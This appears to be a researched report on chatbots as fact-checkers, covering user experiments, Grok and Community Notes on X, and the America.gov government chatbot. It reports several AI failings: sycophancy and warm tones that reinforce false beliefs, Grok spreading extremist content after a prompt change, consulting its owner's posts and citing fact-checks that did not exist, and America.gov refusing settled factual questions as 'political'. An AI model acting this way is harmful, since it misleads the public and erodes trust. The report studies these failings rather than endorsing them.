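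The size of these shifts is less certain than their direction. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between, and some people may have changed their rating because the second question seemed to invite it. The chatbots' errors also weren't random, and probably fell on headlines that were harder to judge, where people may be easier to sway.

"Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had raised it. For true headlines, the direction differed between the two experiments, and not all of these shifts were reliable. Wording may explain the contrast with ChatGPT, since "unverifiable" sounds like a criticism and "it is possible that" sounds like encouragement. A public body that lets its chatbot abstain should test how citizens understand the exact phrase it uses.

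People also follow wrong advice from other sources. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which mistaken warning labels lowered trust in accurate news, and another study which found that language models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they lowered it. A chatbot may differ in how many people it can mislead with the same error. Neither headline experiment put an institution's name on the verdict, so they can't show whether a ministry's logo would make people more trusting or more suspicious.

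### Friendly answers and verification buttons

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that people rated false health information as more credible when a chatbot gave it in a more conversational style. They told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prepared question and received a false answer, written in a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of these answers said ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

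A chatty style makes people trust medical information more, even though it doesn't make the information any better. Liao and Sundar explain this through the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't notice emotions. People are less likely to think this way when the style is chatty.

The experiment also compared ways of prompting people to check. Some people saw only a small warning icon, some could press a button to check the evidence, some had to press it before continuing, and some saw neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who had the option pressed it, and they may have been more suspicious from the start, but that can't explain the drop among people who were required to press it.

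Every answer in this experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, even if the button simply made people doubt everything. To show that checking helps, an experiment would also need to include correct answers and measure whether people still believed them afterwards.

Another limit of voluntary tools is that an optional button would mostly serve people who were going to check anyway. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that some users always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, and that this depends on the user's own characteristics. Their finding fits the split between people who opened nearly all of ChatGPT's verdicts and people who opened few.

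Yazan and colleagues also found that a warm tone made people agree more often with wrong answers. Training for warmth makes models endorse more of users' false beliefs, so a friendly public chatbot could be wrong more often and more convincing when it is wrong.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks is a rough measure of the model's internal confidence. Chatbots don't normally display this number, so readers have to judge an answer's reliability from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information readers lose as a result. Its 301 participants read answers from three models, all now old, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

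The participants generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

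Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 54% of pairs when the explanations were roughly 60 to 115 words long, and in 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". That difference could be due to chance.

Readers were less confident in an answer when it included "I am not sure" and more confident when it included "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and they told right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

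But their own answers did not improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Honest doubt is therefore most useful to someone who can ask an expert or look up the source.

A model's stated confidence can't replace the internal measure, because the models in the Lenz experiment usually rated their confidence close to the maximum. Readers also differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean, according to earlier research cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and many find exact percentages hard to interpret.

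Explanations may matter less than developers hope. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were equally confident in their own decisions whether they got an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty or none. On a seven-point scale, they were about a quarter of a point more confident when the system's certainty was high, and only 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong. An earlier experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who checked claims with a model's help were often confident in their mistakes. They were more confident with retrieved passages than with the model's explanations, whether or not they judged the claim correctly.

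People's confidence also depends on whether the model agrees with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a sycophantic one on a range of decisions. After talking to the sycophantic one, people were more confident in whichever answer they had initially leaned towards. The ordinary one tended to lower that confidence, though less reliably. Someone who argues a model into agreeing with a false belief may therefore become more confident in it.

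### Caseworkers, cadets and civil servants

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well trained staff catch a chatbot's mistakes. The participants were 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. They answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about benefit rules, such as whether an applicant can deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong.

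Alone, the caseworkers got 49% right. With a chatbot that was right 53% to 73% of the time they got 57%, and with one that was right at least 96% of the time they got 76%. Even a mediocre chatbot therefore helped on average. But wrong suggestions did a lot of harm on individual questions, especially those that most caseworkers could answer unaided. The following figures come from 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion:

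| Questions | Right without chatbot | Right after correct suggestion | Right after wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | about 25% | over 80% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | about 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | about 19% | about 35% |

The last column is a calculation from the others and shows where the chatbot starts to do more good than harm:

accuracy needed = (right alone − right after wrong suggestion) / (right after correct suggestion − right after wrong suggestion)

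Almost any chatbot helps caseworkers with hard questions, which they often get wrong on their own, but a chatbot has to be very accurate to avoid making their answers to easy questions worse. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them, but it suggests that a single overall accuracy score is a poor basis for deciding whether to give staff a chatbot. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment was right on 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions, but only 76% of the same questions with free-text answers. If it were no more accurate than that on easy questions, it could make experienced staff worse at them.

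The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04. They agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones, and years of experience made little difference. They also rejected many correct suggestions, and got only 65% of the hard questions right even when the chatbot was always right. Telling staff to trust the tool less would lead them to reject more correct suggestions, while telling them to trust it more would let more errors through.

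Institutions therefore cannot rely on human review to remove a known share of errors. These caseworkers were not civil servants, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could check the model's suggestion only against their own knowledge. An official who could consult the rules might do much better. Gosciak and colleagues propose showing exact quotations from the rules as one remedy, though these help only if staff have time to read them.

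Some professional groups follow wrong AI advice less often than the public does. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point and members of the public did an identification task with advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong on an easy task, the odds of following it were about 60% lower for West Point participants than for the public. People's beliefs about AI did not predict who would follow the advice. The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference between the groups, since military training, age and selection could all have contributed.

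Officials may also show selective adherence, following a machine's advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Two Dutch experiments tested this by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. However, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the source. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants found neither extra trust in the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made the officials more careful.

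These results are compatible with those from the caseworkers. The Dutch experiments tested whether people follow a machine more than a human adviser, while the American one tested whether a wrong suggestion is worse than none. People can follow human and machine advice equally and still be misled by either. The Dutch participants saw only predictions. A language model also gives reasons, and it could give plausible ones for a prejudiced conclusion. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, on behavioural research in public administration, lists automation bias and selective adherence among the risks of AI for civil servants and calls for more research.

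### How many people ask, and how far they trust

The share of people who could encounter a model's verdict is growing. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a survey of nine countries including the United States, Japan and Argentina, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week. The figure was 24% a year earlier (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). "Information" here covers far more than news. In the institute's separate Digital News Report, 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year, as did 16% of those under 35 (Advanced Television, 2026, *Trust in news hits record low*).

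The estimates vary even more for political facts, as the conflicting surveys about the American midterms showed. McVerry writes that people also increasingly trust chatbots on health and personal finance. Many people also read AI-written text without asking for it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% of respondents in the nine countries had seen an AI-made bullet-point news summary in the past week.

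Only 12% of respondents in the same survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. This does not show that the rest distrust chatbots' answers, since someone may object to a newspaper without journalists and still believe a chatbot about a tax deadline. Survey answers are also a weak guide to behaviour, as the caseworkers' mistaken impressions of their own chatbots suggest. A ministry that wants to know whether citizens believe its chatbot would learn more by having them answer questions with its help than by asking how much they trust it.

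### Repeated use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and people may behave differently once they know a tool well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. Someone who gets fifty correct answers from a chatbot may stop checking, and someone who catches an embarrassing mistake in the first week may ignore good advice for months.

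Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether news items with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. In each session they then judged new items without the chatbot. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. But their accuracy on the new items was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

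Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's own ability to spot misinformation. But their study had no group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, so boredom could also have caused the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 7 points over the month, which could be chance. This suggests that much of the larger drop came from tiredness or from relying on the chatbot within a session. The evidence is stronger that a month of correct explanations did not make people noticeably better at judging news alone.

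The chatbot in that experiment was also unusually reliable because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong, so participants had little chance to learn when to doubt it. Real users would encounter occasional mistakes, which might make them more careful or might go unnoticed.

Short experiments also leave out the consequences of a decision. A paid volunteer who believes a false headline loses nothing, while an official who wrongly refuses a benefit may have to answer to a supervisor or a court. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that accountability appears to affect automation bias. Accountability could make officials check more carefully, but a heavy caseload could make them check less. The caseworkers, who had no clients waiting, spent a median of 37 seconds on each question with a chatbot and 38 without.

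Half the headlines in the experiments were false, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would in ordinary use, where false claims are probably rarer.

Officials have passed on information that a model made up, so review can fail in real workplaces, but these cases don't show how often it does. To measure that, an agency could give a chatbot to a random half of its staff for several months and have specialists grade a sample of decisions from both halves. If the specialists scored the cases in which the chatbot was wrong separately, the agency could see how many of its errors the staff caught.

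## Fact-checking by language models on X

People on X use language models to check claims in public, so researchers can see the disputed post, the question and the answer without setting up an experiment. The platform has two separate systems for this. Users can tag a bot such as Grok under a post, and nobody reviews its reply before it appears. Elon Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI. Since September 2025, programs called AI writers have also been able to propose Community Notes, the short corrections that X shows under misleading posts. A proposed note appears only if human raters who usually disagree with one another approve it.

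### Who asks the bots

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every fact-check request made in English to Grok and Perplexity in 2025, and counted 1.56 million. An early version of the paper counted 1,671,841 requests, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

Rand wrote in a thread about the early version that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts, and both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. Studies with professional fact-checkers and with crowds had found the same pattern. These ratings give no sign that Grok favours the party most of its users support. They do not show how often Republicans post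 falsehoods in general, because users chose which posts to question.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok in all languages from its first three months on X, March to May 2025. They used a language model to sort them by purpose. Requests for information were the most common (36.6%), followed by requests to verify a claim (17.8%). The share of verification requests was more than twice that in Renault and colleagues' data, probably because the two teams identified such requests differently.

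Half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply received no likes, reposts or answers. Most verdicts therefore reach the person who asked and a few others in the thread. These medians don't reflect the rare reply that spreads widely or that someone quotes elsewhere as proof.

Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once, and they describe its adoption as "widespread but shallow". Their sample can't really support that description. Renault and colleagues' figures imply about 22 million interactions with the two bots in 2025, so a sample of 169,137 contains only a small part of the traffic and would miss most repeat questions. If the sample had included one exchange in ten, 80% of the people who had asked Grok five times and appeared in the sample would appear only once.

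Many of the posts that people ask Grok to check are accurate, at least by Grok's own verdicts. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the original posts and called 51.4% of them true. A bot's errors on true claims could therefore affect about half of the questions on X.

### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

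In the early version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The figures given earlier, 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers, come from the latest version, from September 2026, and cover 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, both bots had answered all of these posts, and the possible ratings were true, false and uncertain.

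The gap between Grok and the humans shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. More than half of the change came from lower agreement among the humans rather than better answers by Grok. The larger sample most likely explains the change, because chance can easily shift a percentage based on 100 posts by several points. The newer figures are the better estimate, but 188 posts are still too few to show whether Grok really matched the professionals or fell slightly short.

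Grok's agreement rate does not establish that it was as reliable as a professional. Two professionals might disagree mostly about whether a doubtful post is false or uncertain, while a bot with the same agreement rate might more often call false posts true.

Grok and Perplexity also disagreed with each other. In the early version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

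Newer models probably do better. The replies in the comparison with 188 posts came from Grok 3. When the researchers used Grok 4 through xAI's API on the original 100 posts, it agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Both the model and the set-up had changed, so it's unclear which helped.

Wack and Warren used Perplexity's search model to judge the central claims in 600 requests from early 2026. Where it reached a clear judgement, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than 57.9%, but they exclude posts on which Grok's verdict was mixed. Perplexity could resolve 167 of the mixed cases in the sample and judged 100 of them accurate. The two models may also agree because they made the same error.

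### Grok in wartime

Users also ask Grok about wars as they happen. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from DFRLab, the digital research lab of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025. False material at the time included AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled pictures from other wars.

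Grok gave inaccurate answers and contradicted itself. According to Arab News, DFRLab concluded that Grok had "significant flaws and limitations" as a source of reliable information in a crisis.

The model has changed several times since then. ASL19, an organisation that works on internet freedom in Iran, looked at Grok again in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). It found a mixed record during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and writes that manipulated content was far more widespread than in earlier conflicts. Full Fact's trial found a similar weakness in several chatbots, where most of the major errors came from pictures and videos.

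### Readers' reactions to Grok's name

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check moved people's beliefs towards its verdict, about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to the verdict when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

He et al. found that a chatbot's political leaning made little difference to how far it changed people's trust in headlines, but their chatbots had no famous owner. People may judge Grok partly by what they think of Musk. If so, the same correct answer would persuade fewer people under Grok's name than under a less political one, and a public body that chose Grok would face the same problem.

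### Changes to Grok's instructions

An operator can change all of a bot's answers at once through the system prompt. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. In early July, the company added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them.

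Within days Grok was spreading conspiracy theories about Jewish people and calling itself "MechaHitler", as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) recounts. xAI removed the line and apologised, saying that an update to the bot's instructions had made it echo users' extremist posts. How much each instruction contributed is uncertain, but by xAI's own account, a change outside the language model itself altered the answers.

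At about the same time, the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. This is a serious conflict of interest for a fact-checker, because Musk takes part in many of the disputes that users ask Grok to settle. A user who saw only the finished reply would not know about the search. xAI adjusted Grok's instructions again soon afterwards.

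These changes complicate the research as well, since Renault and colleagues' data mix answers that Grok gave under several sets of instructions.

Musk's influence has not consistently pushed Grok's verdicts to the right. In an essay summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that Grok's answers still resemble those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini despite efforts to make it "anti-woke". The finding that Grok rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats' supports his argument.

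But results can vary with the task. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study that asked models whom to vote for in almost 500 races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, while the GPT model leaned Democratic. Grok relied partly on conservative sources, and without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its search results seem to have strongly influenced its recommendations.

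The researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. Publishing a system prompt is therefore only a partial safeguard, because the operator can add instructions that outsiders don't see. This matters beyond X now that the American government uses Grok in America.gov.

### How Community Notes selects a note

Users who join Community Notes write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, so the programme does not rely on a single operator's judgement. It uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people with different views find helpful. If X instead displayed the notes with the most positive ratings, a large group with one political view could push through notes that only its own side liked.

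Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, when the platform was still Twitter and the programme was called Birdwatch. The algorithm converts ratings into numbers (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and tries to predict each one:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The term μ (mu) is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept is high for people who rate every note generously. The two factors represent viewpoints, and their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note intercept captures the remaining approval and serves as the note's helpfulness score. Software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. The software isn't given raters' politics, but negative rater factors tend to correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

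Suppose that μ and the rater intercepts add up to 0.3, that left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, and that X displays notes with a score above 0.40. Two notes receive 100 ratings each:

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | All ratings | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 say helpful | 0 of 10 say helpful | 90% helpful | 0.20 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 say helpful | 40 of 50 say helpful | 80% helpful | 0.50 |

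Note A's factor is −0.5, so the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right. The viewpoint term explains most of Note A's approval. Note B's factor is zero, so its approval counts towards its score. X would display Note B and not Note A, although Note A has more positive ratings.

The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, so that a handful of enthusiastic raters can't get a note displayed. This pull matters less as ratings accumulate. If all the other terms stay fixed, the score is:

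score = average leftover rating × n / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of ratings, λ (lambda) is the strength of the pull, and the leftover rating is what remains after subtracting every other term in the prediction. If the leftover rating is 0.5 and λ is set to 10 for illustration, a note with 51 ratings scores 0.42 and one with 22 scores 0.34. Two equally popular notes can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold because one appeared earlier and collected more ratings.

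Contributors can also write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but Wack and Warren found a rule in the programme's code that prevents X from displaying these notes, however good their ratings are. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Unlike Grok, Community Notes therefore can't reassure readers that a post is true.

### An AI writer's three months on X

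*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* describes an AI note writer that Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker built and tested on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and, if so, drafted it. The program skipped 29.0% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9% because it lacked evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-made.

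Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written about the same set of posts. In total, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The AI notes did better with every political group:

| Raters | AI notes, average share of "helpful" ratings | Human notes, average share of "helpful" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

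X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing explains much of this gap. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, whereas an AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, so the algorithm lowered the AI notes' scores more.

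The gap almost disappears in fairer comparisons:

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Same post, written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The last row is the most convincing because both notes had similar chances to attract ratings. But it covers only 405 notes, so there could still be a real difference of several points in either direction. Requiring 30 ratings keeps 64% of the human notes but only 42% of the AI notes, and the AI notes that pass may be unusually good or about unusually popular posts.

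These results show that the AI writer was roughly as successful as the human writers once timing was similar, but they are weaker evidence that it was better. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. Li and Bakker also compared the notes' helpfulness scores within each post. With every post weighted equally, the AI note had the higher score 46.4% of the time.

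Matching the average human note is still useful, because most human contributors rarely get their notes displayed. The AI writer had a higher display rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. It could also cover far more posts than a volunteer, limited only by its developers' budget.

### Helpful notes and accurate notes

These ratings don't show that a note is true. Raters don't have to check its sources, and they may reward a neutral tone or a familiar news outlet. The reasons some raters attach to their ratings suggest that style and sourcing account for much of the AI writer's advantage. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters praised the AI notes' sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%) and complained less often about argumentative or biased language (15.4% against 22.3%).

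Raters did not find the AI notes more accurate than the human notes. They called the AI note incorrect in 24.0% of negative or lukewarm ratings and the human note incorrect in 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. These percentages reflect only the raters' opinions of accuracy.

Raters also called the AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), in many cases because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Its advantage was clearest on health and conspiracy theories, for which good sources are plentiful, and it had little or no advantage on AI-generated content.

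Bridging is a reasonable way to reduce partisan abuse, but agreement between the two sides doesn't make a note true. If people on both sides share a misconception, a note that repeats it can score well. If one side rejects an accurate correction, as the right-leaning raters rejected Note A in the example, the correction may never appear. Li and Bakker are aware of this limit and say that Community Notes rewards consensus across perspectives, not "simple accuracy".

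### The "No Kings" video

An AI-written note can mislead people before anyone has approved it, as happened in late 2025. The American news channel MSNBC had used a video of a "No Kings" protest, part of a series of marches against Donald Trump. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an AI writer proposed a note with the wrong date for the video, and that people accused the channel of manipulation. Someone had taken a screenshot of the note before enough people had rated it, and the screenshot spread the false claim. NewsGuard and the BBC both found that the video was from the protest in October 2025.

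Grok also wrongly told users that the video dated from 2017, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. It referred to "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist, and had relied on a proposed Community Note that contained no evidence for the date. Two days later, Grok gave the right year.

Raters had not finished rating the false note, so the episode doesn't show that they approved it. Columbia Journalism Review describes other errors by AI writers that raters stopped. But rating controls only what X displays under a post, not what people copy from the list of proposed notes or what Grok uses as evidence.

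The AI writer responsible, which X had named Zesty Walnut Grackle, was the programme's most prolific contributor at the time. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported in November that the bot had published 1,143 notes since the start of September. At that volume, an error rate of 1% would mean about eleven wrong notes in under three months.

Grok and Community Notes also draw on each other in less visible ways. Li and Bakker's AI writer used a Grok model to find evidence, and 2.6% of the human notes in their study linked to Grok's answers. A user who sees Grok and a Community Note agree might think two independent sources have confirmed the claim, when one may have copied the other.

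Community Notes and Grok, X's own chatbot, can contradict each other. Wack and Warren found 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true. A language model classified 57.3% of these notes as calling the post's central claim false, but no human checked the classification, so the exact share is uncertain. Anyone reading such a thread would see a warning under the post and a reply from Grok confirming the post's claim.

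### Speed, coverage and the volunteers

Grok's main advantage over Community Notes is speed. In Wack and Warren's sample, it typically replied 59 seconds after the question. X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts users had asked Grok about, and those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Bobek and colleagues also found in 2025 that, among posts that eventually received a helpful note, users had asked Grok before the note appeared in 85.7% of cases.

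A bot could therefore give readers a provisional answer until a note is ready. This works only if the answer is clearly marked as provisional and its readers also see the later correction. Someone who asks Grok in the first hour and never returns to the thread will be left with its first verdict.

Easy answers from Grok may reduce the number of volunteers who write Community Notes. A study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which Indicator describes, used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that projection. Other changes at X could have contributed, and three months is a short time from which to judge a trend. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes, but say their data don't show that Grok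 caused it.

Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were as likely to receive a helpful note as otherwise similar posts. This is consistent with a general decline in notes. People might stop writing notes altogether because they can ask Grok, which would reduce notes on all posts, whether or not anyone had asked Grok about them.

AI writers have made up for much of the decline in notes written by humans. Their share of the notes that X displays rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. Indicator reported that by May, eight AI writers were producing half of all notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in the programme's data up to March 2026.

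With so few AI writers, one developer's choice of search tool or prompt can affect thousands of notes. Indicator found that the languages and topics the bots covered reflected how their developers had set them up. AI writers that use the same underlying models can also make the same mistakes, whereas hundreds of volunteers would tend to make different ones.

Only people can rate the notes, however. If AI writers propose more notes while fewer volunteers rate them, each note will receive fewer ratings. The algorithm will pull more scores towards zero, and accurate notes will take longer to appear or never appear. X could lower the threshold to compensate, but it would then display notes that fewer people had examined.

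## Government chatbots that answer the public

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that bases its answers on official government sources. The US government publishes these answers under its own name, whereas a bot's answers on X appear under the name of a private company. The chatbot uses two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led the development, as Legum reported in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026).

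Americans usually have to find the right agency's website before they can look up a rule. America.gov is supposed to turn "29,000 websites into one", according to Scribner's *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026). People can ask it about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines, speak instead of typing, and upload PDF files (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). It uses curated retrieval on a very large scale. Most early press coverage, however, concerned questions about Trump.

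### The first two days

Reporters asked the chatbot about subjects on which Trump often makes false claims. The answers below come from Legum and from an Associated Press report published as Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) and as ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026).

| Trump's claim | Answer from America.gov |
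|---|---|
| Fraud cost him the 2020 election | Federal sources show isolated crimes, but no fraud that changed the outcome |
| He might be able to serve a third term | The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice |
| Climate change is a hoax | Recent warming comes largely from human emissions |
| Grocery prices have come "way down" | They have not fallen sharply since January 2025 |
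| Americans pay the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs | Official data do not show this |
| The country required 72 "jabs" for children | It did not; the federal health agency issues guidance to clinicians |
| He was the first president to give up his salary | Washington, Hoover and Kennedy did so before him |

The chatbot began refusing to answer some of these questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch, and its behaviour changed several times over the next day and a half. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, compared the answers she and her Axios colleagues received in different parts of the country. The news agency AFP also tried the chatbot on both days, for The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

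| When | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, early in the day | 2020 election | Answered | Weissert |
| 29 September, during the launch | 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions | Refused as political | Weissert |
| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | Answered | Legum |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
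| 30 September, morning | 2020 election | Refused for some users, answered for others | Lotz |
| 30 September, time not given | Fraud in the 2020 election | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, time not given | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answered | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, late afternoon | 2020 election | Answered | Lotz |

At about 9:15 on the second morning, Lotz asked who had won the 2020 presidential election. The chatbot replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." It gave her similar replies about Barack Obama's birthplace and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering her again.

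### How accurate the answers were

The reported answers hold up well. For example, Trump had claimed that "tens of thousands" of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden. Legum supports the answer on this claim by citing 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, which is written for family farmers. That figure covers only one year and one type of bankruptcy, but four years at that rate would come to fewer than 600.

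The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by AFP, concluded from initial analyses that the chatbot generally gave evidence-based answers, even when they contradicted the administration. This is good evidence that an official chatbot can be accurate even when accuracy is against the interests of the politicians who run it. But it doesn't establish how often the chatbot is accurate, because reporters picked claims that were already known to be false and on which federal records are clear. A chatbot could answer all of those correctly and still get the rules for a disability benefit wrong.

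A likely reason for the contradictions is that the White House did not write most of the sources. Statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics compile the price data under every president, and the 2020 electoral votes are a matter of record. A model that summarises such sources faithfully will contradict any presidential claim that conflicts with them.

### Why the answers changed

Fortune published the AP report with the headline claim that the White House had "made the chatbot stop answering". Nothing in the report shows this, and ABC News ran the same text under a headline without the claim. Legum writes that the administration censored the chatbot, but this is also an inference from the timing. Technical experts gave Lotz several plausible explanations, most of them innocent.

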